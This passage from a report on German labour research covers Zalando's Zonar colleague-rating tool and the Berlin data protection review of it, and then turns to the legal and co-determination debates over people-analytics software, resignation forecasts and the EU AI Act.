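During the proceedings, Zalando produced decisions from 2016 and 2017 in which the general works council of Zalando Logistics SE, a group company based in Erfurt, agreed to Zonar and some of its modules. The authors had emailed Zalando before publication to ask how it had organised training, participation and information about the tool, but got no answer. The higher court found this question too vague and said they should have asked directly whether Zalando had introduced Zonar without any works council involvement.

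The authors deleted the sentence and changed nothing else. They point out that they had studied the Berlin offices, not Erfurt. The sentence was too broad as a claim about the whole group, but the Erfurt decisions don't show that anyone represented the Berlin office staff when Zalando introduced Zonar. The ruling also did not affect the findings on stress, competition and pay.

### The data protection review

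The study had more effect through the Berlin data protection commissioner (BlnBDI), who opened a review after the media reported on it. BlnBDI's closing memo, *Abschlussvermerk zu „ZONAR“, dem 360-Grad Feedbacktool von Zalando* (18 December 2020), records the result. The authority knew of no comparable system, so it drew up its own criteria and then told Zalando what to change, and Zalando complied.

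The first criterion was that the prospect of being rated by any colleague must not make staff feel under constant surveillance. The authority demanded a veto for employees who could not agree with their supervisor on the raters. Zalando also cut the recommended number of raters per person from eight to three. Schulte (2021), in *Zalando has apparently changed its controversial human resources software*, wrongly wrote that each employee could now rate only three others.

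The second was to collect as little data as possible. Fewer raters already meant less data. Zalando also gave up its plan to store feedback over several rounds and can now go back only to the last round. The final result may stay in the personnel file for as long as the person works there, like an ordinary appraisal. Zalando had dropped the points scale on its own initiative because it did not find the scale useful, and the cap on weaknesses can't work without points.

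The third was employees' access to their ratings. Zalando feared that colleagues would stop being honest if the person they rated could read everything. BlnBDI replied that raters were doing a job for the employer, so their privacy could not automatically come first. Employees can therefore see their ratings once the round is over, but Zalando does not have to show supervisors what their own subordinates wrote.

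After these changes, the authority considered the system permissible and closed the case. It had received no complaints about Zonar. That could mean most staff did not mind it much, but people who worry about their contract may also hesitate to complain about their employer.

The memo contradicts the study on two points. The authority found that raters had kept to professional matters, while interviewees said that ratings covered a person's whole personality. Reading the comments would not settle which account is right, because a comment can look factual even if dislike lies behind it. The authority also found that non-participants had suffered no disadvantage, while Staab and Geschke report that non-participants missed out on the promotions Zonar helped to distribute. In the interviews, outright refusal had led to a resignation or was about to lead to the person leaving.

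### Was Zonar algorithmic management?

Staab and Geschke present Zonar as a particularly comprehensive case of algorithmic management, in which software does part of a supervisor's job. In their account, an algorithm turned the ratings into individual scores, which divided the staff into three groups. Böckler Impuls' *Zalando-Beschäftigte im Bewertungsstress* (2019) passed their account on to works councils and union members, writing that apps and algorithms assessed employees' performance.

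The authority found no proof that algorithms produced the ratings. Supervisors proposed them and committees made the final decision, as Zalando had said in its reply. The study also describes a committee deciding on the groups. The memo does not say whether anyone inspected the code, and a lack of proof does not establish that no algorithm produced the ratings. But the authors had no access to the code, so the burden of proof is on them.

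Some automation is well documented. The software collected the ratings, calculated averages for the charts and enforced the cap, a coded limit on how favourably people could rate each other that raters could not override. In this limited sense, version 2.0 was algorithmic management. The version the authority approved, without points, looks more like an online form for 360-degree feedback, a much older method in which colleagues, superiors and subordinates assess the same person. In a study of workplace surveillance for the research institute Cracked Labs, Christl likewise discusses Zalando under comprehensive rating systems, together with the personnel software SAP SuccessFactors and Workday, and covers automated management separately.

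At Zalando, unlike at Foodora, colleagues monitored each other and people made the decisions. The case therefore supports Lücking's claim only in part. Zalando brought the logic of online customer ratings into its offices, but there is no good evidence that it let software make decisions about staff. The complaints about surveillance don't depend on whether it did, because a colleague's written comment can cause as much worry as a calculated score. The authority took that worry seriously even though it rejected the claim about algorithms.

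### The union, the works councils and the tool

The service union ver.di had been criticising employee representation at Zalando long before the study. In 2014 the company became a European company (SE) and set up a works council under European law, which had rights only to information and consultation. Turnout in the election was 25 percent, and a ver.di official complained that the two-stage procedure gave critical candidates no chance. Zalando also ran its own body, Zalando Employee Participation, which had no statutory powers.

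When the study came out, the press quickly picked up union criticism of "anti-employee" surveillance at Zalando. Zalando countered that Zonar had been approved by works councils "and therefore also by Verdi". This overstated the union's role, since works councils are legally independent of unions, even if some council members belong to one. But it was awkward for ver.di that employee representatives in Erfurt had agreed to the tool.

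Staab and Geschke had urged unions to use data protection law more, because a single employee can complain to the authority without a works council or a well-organised workforce. Ver.di does not seem to have followed this advice in Zonar's case, since the authority had still received no complaint 13 months later. Press coverage prompted the review. Ver.di's later strikes at Zalando were about warehouse pay. In December 2024, several hundred workers in Mönchengladbach walked out to demand the collective agreement for retail and logistics.

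In October 2020, about 5,000 employees of Zalando SE in Berlin elected a works council under German law for the first time. Plans for the election were public by March, a few months after the dispute over the study, but there is no evidence that the study prompted them. Dortmund has since gained a council too, and the group now has eight local works councils. The Berlin council has co-determination rights that the older European body lacked, including a say in monitoring software.

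Zalando had meanwhile dropped the name Zonar. In an internal presentation from February 2020, it told staff to say "Feedback App" instead. The researchers wondered at the time whether more than the name would change, and by the end of the year Zalando had also dropped the points scale. The original criticism continued even after these changes, and in January 2026 the World Socialist Web Site (2026) still wrote in the present tense that Zonar puts employees under constant pressure to perform.

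Colleague ratings were also becoming more common elsewhere. In April 2021, BlnBDI (2021) reported that more and more companies, especially young ones, were using 360-degree feedback.

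## Personnel software and the rights of works councils

Zonar collected ratings that colleagues at Zalando had to write, whereas people analytics software mostly uses data a company already has, such as pay, absences, training records and emails. It looks for patterns in these data and uses them to describe a workforce, forecast what people will do or recommend a decision. For example, it can estimate how likely each employee is to resign by comparing current staff with people who have left. Someone with a long commute and no pay rise in three years might get a high score.

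From about 2018 to 2020 the foundation paid AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, to examine what personnel software is allowed to do in Germany. AlgorithmWatch's *Positionen zum Einsatz von KI im Personalmanagement* names products of this kind from Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Workday. Vendors usually kept their models and training data secret, arguing that competitors would copy them and that employees who knew how a score worked could manipulate it.

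The project relied on a legal opinion by Peter Wedde, a specialist in labour law and digitalisation, and an ethical opinion by Michele Loi, an ethicist at the University of Zurich. AlgorithmWatch and the mathematician Sebastian Stiller also wrote a list of questions that works councils and personnel managers can ask vendors without demanding the program code.

Spielkamp and Gießler (2020), in *Automatisiertes Personalmanagement und Mitbestimmung*, concluded that companies using personnel software may be breaking the law, often without realising it. This conclusion is tentative because they did not count how many companies had the necessary permissions, though they expected that many did not.

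### The legal argument

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the German Federal Data Protection Act, an employer may process employees' data without their consent if this is necessary to hire them, employ them or end their employment. Wedde (2020), in *Automatisierung im Personalmanagement*, gives names and home addresses as examples of such data. Passing the addresses to an outside fitness portal is not necessary for these purposes, so it requires consent.

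According to AlgorithmWatch, forecasts of individual behaviour also fail the necessity test, because a company can employ someone without knowing how likely they are to resign. To make such forecasts, the company therefore needs either that person's consent or a works agreement, a contract between employer and works council that applies to the whole establishment.

Consent is a doubtful basis because it has to be voluntary. German law requires anyone judging whether it was voluntary to consider the employee's dependence on the employer and the circumstances in which they agreed. An employee who refuses to let software estimate their chance of resigning may look as if they are planning to resign. Employees can also withdraw consent, and if those who want to leave are the most likely to refuse, the training data will lack the cases most useful for predicting resignations.

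A works agreement avoids the need to ask every employee for consent, but it has limits too. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court considered an agreement that allowed software to record clerks' individual work steps throughout their working time. The software compared each clerk with the group over periods of one, four and 26 weeks. The court found that this put clerks under constant pressure to avoid standing out in the figures, and that the employer's interests did not justify it. Wedde concludes that forecasts of individual behaviour will usually fail the same test of proportionality. If so, a works council could not make most resignation forecasts lawful by agreeing to them.

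Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer has to inform the works council fully and in good time about planned personnel software. The council needs this information to check, for example, whether a program discriminates by age or sex. Some employers say they can't provide it because the vendor hasn't told them how the software works. Wedde argues that employers have to organise their business so that they can obey the law, so they must obtain the information by contract or choose another product. Otherwise any company could escape its duties by buying software that it doesn't understand.

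This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out every complex model. Wedde accepts that an employer need not disclose the technical details, and that explaining the system's logic and how it learns can be enough. For a resignation forecast, that might mean listing the data used, their influence on the score, the origin of the training data and the error rates. A vendor could supply all of this for a model whose individual calculations nobody can follow. The argument is strongest against vendors who refuse to provide even this information.

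Enforcement is also uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether a works council can stop a project merely because information is missing. The council has a better chance if the employer ignores a co-determination right, because it can then seek an injunction. Employees without a works council have neither option, and those who sue alone take a personal risk.

Two rulings by the European Court of Justice have since changed the legal background. In March 2023 the court cast doubt on a rule in the state of Hesse almost identical to the German provision on necessity. Employers may therefore rely more on the GDPR itself, which also permits processing for "legitimate interests" unless the interests of the people affected outweigh them. This weakens the claim that employers need either consent or a works agreement, though they would still have to pass the balancing test that Wedde expects forecasts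 to fail.

The second ruling, in December 2024, supports Wedde's caution about works agreements. A German company had transferred employees' data to its parent company to test Workday, and an employee complained that the transfer went beyond what the works agreement allowed. The court held that such agreements must meet the general requirements of the GDPR and that judges can fully review whether they do. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee 200 euros in damages, an amount unlikely to deter a large company.

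### What Wedde and Loi wanted to change

The works council's strongest right concerns technical devices "intended" to monitor behaviour or performance. Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has applied this to any device that can monitor people, whatever the employer intends. Wedde wanted to write this reading into the Act. If the right depended on the employer's intention, a council would have to take the employer's word until monitoring had begun, and by then it could hardly stop the system.

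The right lets a works council limit monitoring by a particular program, if necessary through a conciliation board, but not enforce general rules on AI or data protection. AlgorithmWatch is a little confusing on this point, writing first that works councils can't enforce agreements on people analytics and later that they can take AI systems to conciliation. Both can be true if the first is about permission to process data and the second about monitoring.

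Wedde's main remedy was a separate co-determination right on data protection. Employers could also use only software that they understand in detail and can adapt. For systems that learn, or whose recommendations laypeople can't understand, a works council would automatically be entitled to an outside expert of its choice. Wedde also wanted an employee data protection act that clearly banned inappropriate forecasting and software that analyses speech. One such product, Precire, claimed to infer a job applicant's personality from a 15-minute voice sample, but critics doubted that it worked.

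German labour courts have no general rule against admitting evidence that an employer obtained unlawfully. Wedde also proposed a statutory ban on such evidence, since a right to data protection is weaker if the employer can still use the data to justify a dismissal.

The Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA), by contrast, wants to limit the monitoring right to devices intended for monitoring. Its case is stronger than the unions tend to admit. Almost all office software records who did what and when, and the Federal Labour Court has applied the right even to a spreadsheet used to record attendance. A company may therefore have to negotiate over a program it does not intend to use to check on anyone. Wedde's demand for detailed knowledge would also be hard to meet for cloud software that the vendor keeps changing.

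But the BDA's solution goes too far. A company can buy a personnel system for payroll and later switch on a feature that uses the same data to forecast resignations. A faster procedure for routine software would address much of the employers' complaint without removing the works council's say over such forecasts.

Loi's conditions, as AlgorithmWatch summarises them, start with the GDPR but go beyond legal compliance. Companies should also give employees a say and establish clear accountability. They need people who can judge whether a model is fair and understandable. They should record what happens to employees after the software has assessed them, correct mistakes and compensate those it has treated unfairly. Employees must be able to understand the system's logic and must also benefit from its use.

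The last condition is hard for a resignation forecast to meet. If the software shows that people leave a department after years without a pay rise, the company could raise pay there, which would benefit everyone. But grouped data could show this without a score for each person. Individual scores are more useful for deciding whom to persuade to stay and whom to stop training, and the second use benefits only the employer.

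### Taking part in building the software

Mollen and Hondrich (2023), in *Von der Risikobegrenzung zur Beteiligung*, asked what employees could do besides preventing harm. They reviewed union debates in eight European countries and found many calls for transparency and human oversight, but little practical advice on shaping a system. They cited a 2022 survey in which a third of European employees couldn't say whether algorithmic management affected them at work.

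Mollen and Hondrich divide the development of a machine-learning system into five stages and look in each stage for decisions that employees could influence. Their main example is fictional software that matches staff to internal vacancies. The stages apply equally well to resignation forecasts.

**Defining the problem.** Employees should help decide what the system is for and whether software should do the job. If it will predict resignations, they could insist that it do so only for whole departments. Mollen and Hondrich warn that companies may later treat a forecast as an instruction, although a correlation doesn't show causation. If people with long commutes resign more often, that is no reason to stop hiring them. A central system can also weaken employees' bargaining position, because management learns more about their value and prospects than they know themselves.

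Someone has to decide which departures count as resignations in the training data. If the data include people whose managers pushed them out, the software's predictions will partly reflect whom managers disliked. The number of emails people write is a poor measure of commitment, since those who share an office write fewer. Collecting data on sex, age or ethnic origin intrudes on privacy, but without them it is difficult to find out whether a model treats groups differently. Mollen and Hondrich think employees should have a say in each of these decisions.

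When developers train a model, they choose an objective, a mathematical statement of what the model should achieve, and they can include fairness in it. Suppose model A is wrong about 8 percent of employees, but its error rates for women and men differ by 6 percentage points. Model B is wrong about 9 percent, with a gap of 1 point. A is better on accuracy alone. But if the developers add half the gap to the error rate as a penalty, and a lower score is better, B comes out ahead with 9.5 to A's 11. A works council could negotiate the size of that penalty.

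Employees should also have a say in how the company measures the software's success. In a company of 1,000 employees, 50 of whom will resign within a year, the software might correctly flag 40 of the 50 but also flag 10 percent of the 950 who will stay, which is 95 people. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the software finds 80 percent of leavers, even though only about 30 percent of the 135 people flagged would actually leave.

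A model usually performs worse once it is used on real data, so somebody has to keep checking the results, both overall and for different groups. Even if a manager makes the final decision, they could act on the scores of people they dislike and ignore the rest. Mollen and Hondrich therefore recommend written rules on when people may depart from the software's recommendation, and checks on whether people follow those rules.

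Companies retrain a model when its data become outdated, but by then the model may have influenced the new data. If managers stop offering training to employees with a high predicted risk of leaving, more of them may leave, and the new data will seem to confirm the prediction. A pay rise can have the opposite effect, because a correct forecast looks wrong if the employee then stays. Mollen and Hondrich suggest correcting for the model's influence or, where possible, retraining it on data it hasn't affected.

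The scheme is a good guide to where the important decisions are made. It is less clear whether works councils can use it, because the examples are fictional and the study doesn't follow a council through the process. Most companies also buy personnel software ready-made, after the vendor has made many of the decisions. Mollen and Hondrich reply that a council can go through the same stages afterwards if the vendor supplies proper documentation, which again raises the problem of secrecy that AlgorithmWatch described. They also accept that councils will need outside experts, especially for the data and training stages.

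This is also in some tension with Wedde's opinion. If individual resignation forecasts are usually unlawful, a works council that helps to improve one may make an unacceptable system look respectable. The council would do better to decide at the first stage whether the system is acceptable, and negotiate the details only if it is.

### Effects on employees

A later project studied how people analytics affects employees' self-determination. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin lists the foundation as the project's sponsor from April 2022 to September 2024. *People Analytics aus Perspektive der Selbstbestimmung* (Köhne, Klöpper and colleagues, 2024) uses a psychological theory that people need autonomy, a sense of competence and social ties. It reviews research in business studies and computer science, so it identifies possible effects but doesn't measure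 how common they are in German companies.

The effects depend heavily on how the software is designed. Böckler Impuls' *Gläserne Beschäftigte* (2024), a summary of the article, gives the example of automated shift planning. Employees may feel that software takes their wishes into account better than a human planner does, if they can understand its criteria. If they can't, or if the software leaves their wishes out, they may feel less autonomous. Analysing pay data can also help employees by revealing unfair differences.

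The risks to competence and social ties are less obvious. Managers who trust data more than observation and experience devalue what their staff know, and an apparently objective recommendation is hard to challenge. Constant measurement can encourage competition between colleagues, as interviewees at Zalando reported. Software also records emails more easily than conversations in the corridor, so helping a colleague in person may not be counted.

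Köhne and colleagues recommend involving employee representatives early and thoroughly. The same issue of Böckler Impuls reports on four companies where works councils were already dealing with AI, usually together with data protection officers, outside experts and management. These companies may be more cooperative than most, since they were willing to take part in such a study.

### From the proposals to the law

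The Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021 came closest to one of Wedde's proposals. A works council that has to assess AI to do its job no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert. It still has to agree on the details, including the cost, with the employer. The Act also made clear that employers must inform councils about planned uses of AI, and that councils keep their rights over selection guidelines when AI helps draw them up.

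The project deserves little credit for the basic idea, because the government had announced a rule on experts in its AI strategy of November 2018, before Wedde's opinion of March 2020. Wedde had criticised that version because it would have required employer and council to agree on the expert, which was worse for councils than the existing law. The rule adopted in 2021 is closer to Wedde's automatic entitlement, but this doesn't prove that lawmakers followed the opinion.

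The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies many systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance assessment as high-risk. A resignation forecast would probably fall under these rules if a company used it to decide on promotions or dismissals. Mollen and Hondrich objected that the draft placed most duties on the companies that supply AI and few on employers. The final version goes somewhat further. Employers have to ensure human oversight and inform both the affected employees and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work, but the Act does not require employers to let them decide whether to use it.

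| Proposal in Wedde's opinion | German works council law since 2021 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic right to an outside expert on AI | Largely adopted, but details need agreement | No such right |
| Only software that the employer can explain | Duty to inform the council about planned AI | Suppliers must provide instructions for high-risk systems |
| Co-determination on data protection | Not adopted | No such right |
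| Ban on inappropriate forecasts about employees | Not adopted | No general ban, but duties for high-risk systems |

The AI Act has banned most systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025. The ban covers part of what Wedde feared from speech analysis, but it does not necessarily cover programs that infer personality. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems used in employment to December 2027 at the latest.

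The unions continued to press for the missing parts. In its 2021 comments on the draft AI Act, the DGB had already called for giving employees a say in how companies govern AI and for limits on tracking them with biometric technology and body sensors. In February 2022 it presented its own draft of an employee data protection act, and in April a draft reform of the Works Constitution Act that would widen co-determination. Johanna Wenckebach, then director of the foundation's labour law institute HSI, helped write the reform draft. In February 2023 she and Lücking discussed people analytics and co-determination in *Systemrelevant 131* (2023), an episode of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's podcast.

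These demands overlap with Wedde's, but unions had wanted a law on employee data long before 2020. The opinion gave them detailed legal arguments for extending this demand to new software. In October 2024 the labour and interior ministries produced a draft act that included rules on profiling employees. The governing coalition collapsed the following month, before parliament could pass the act.
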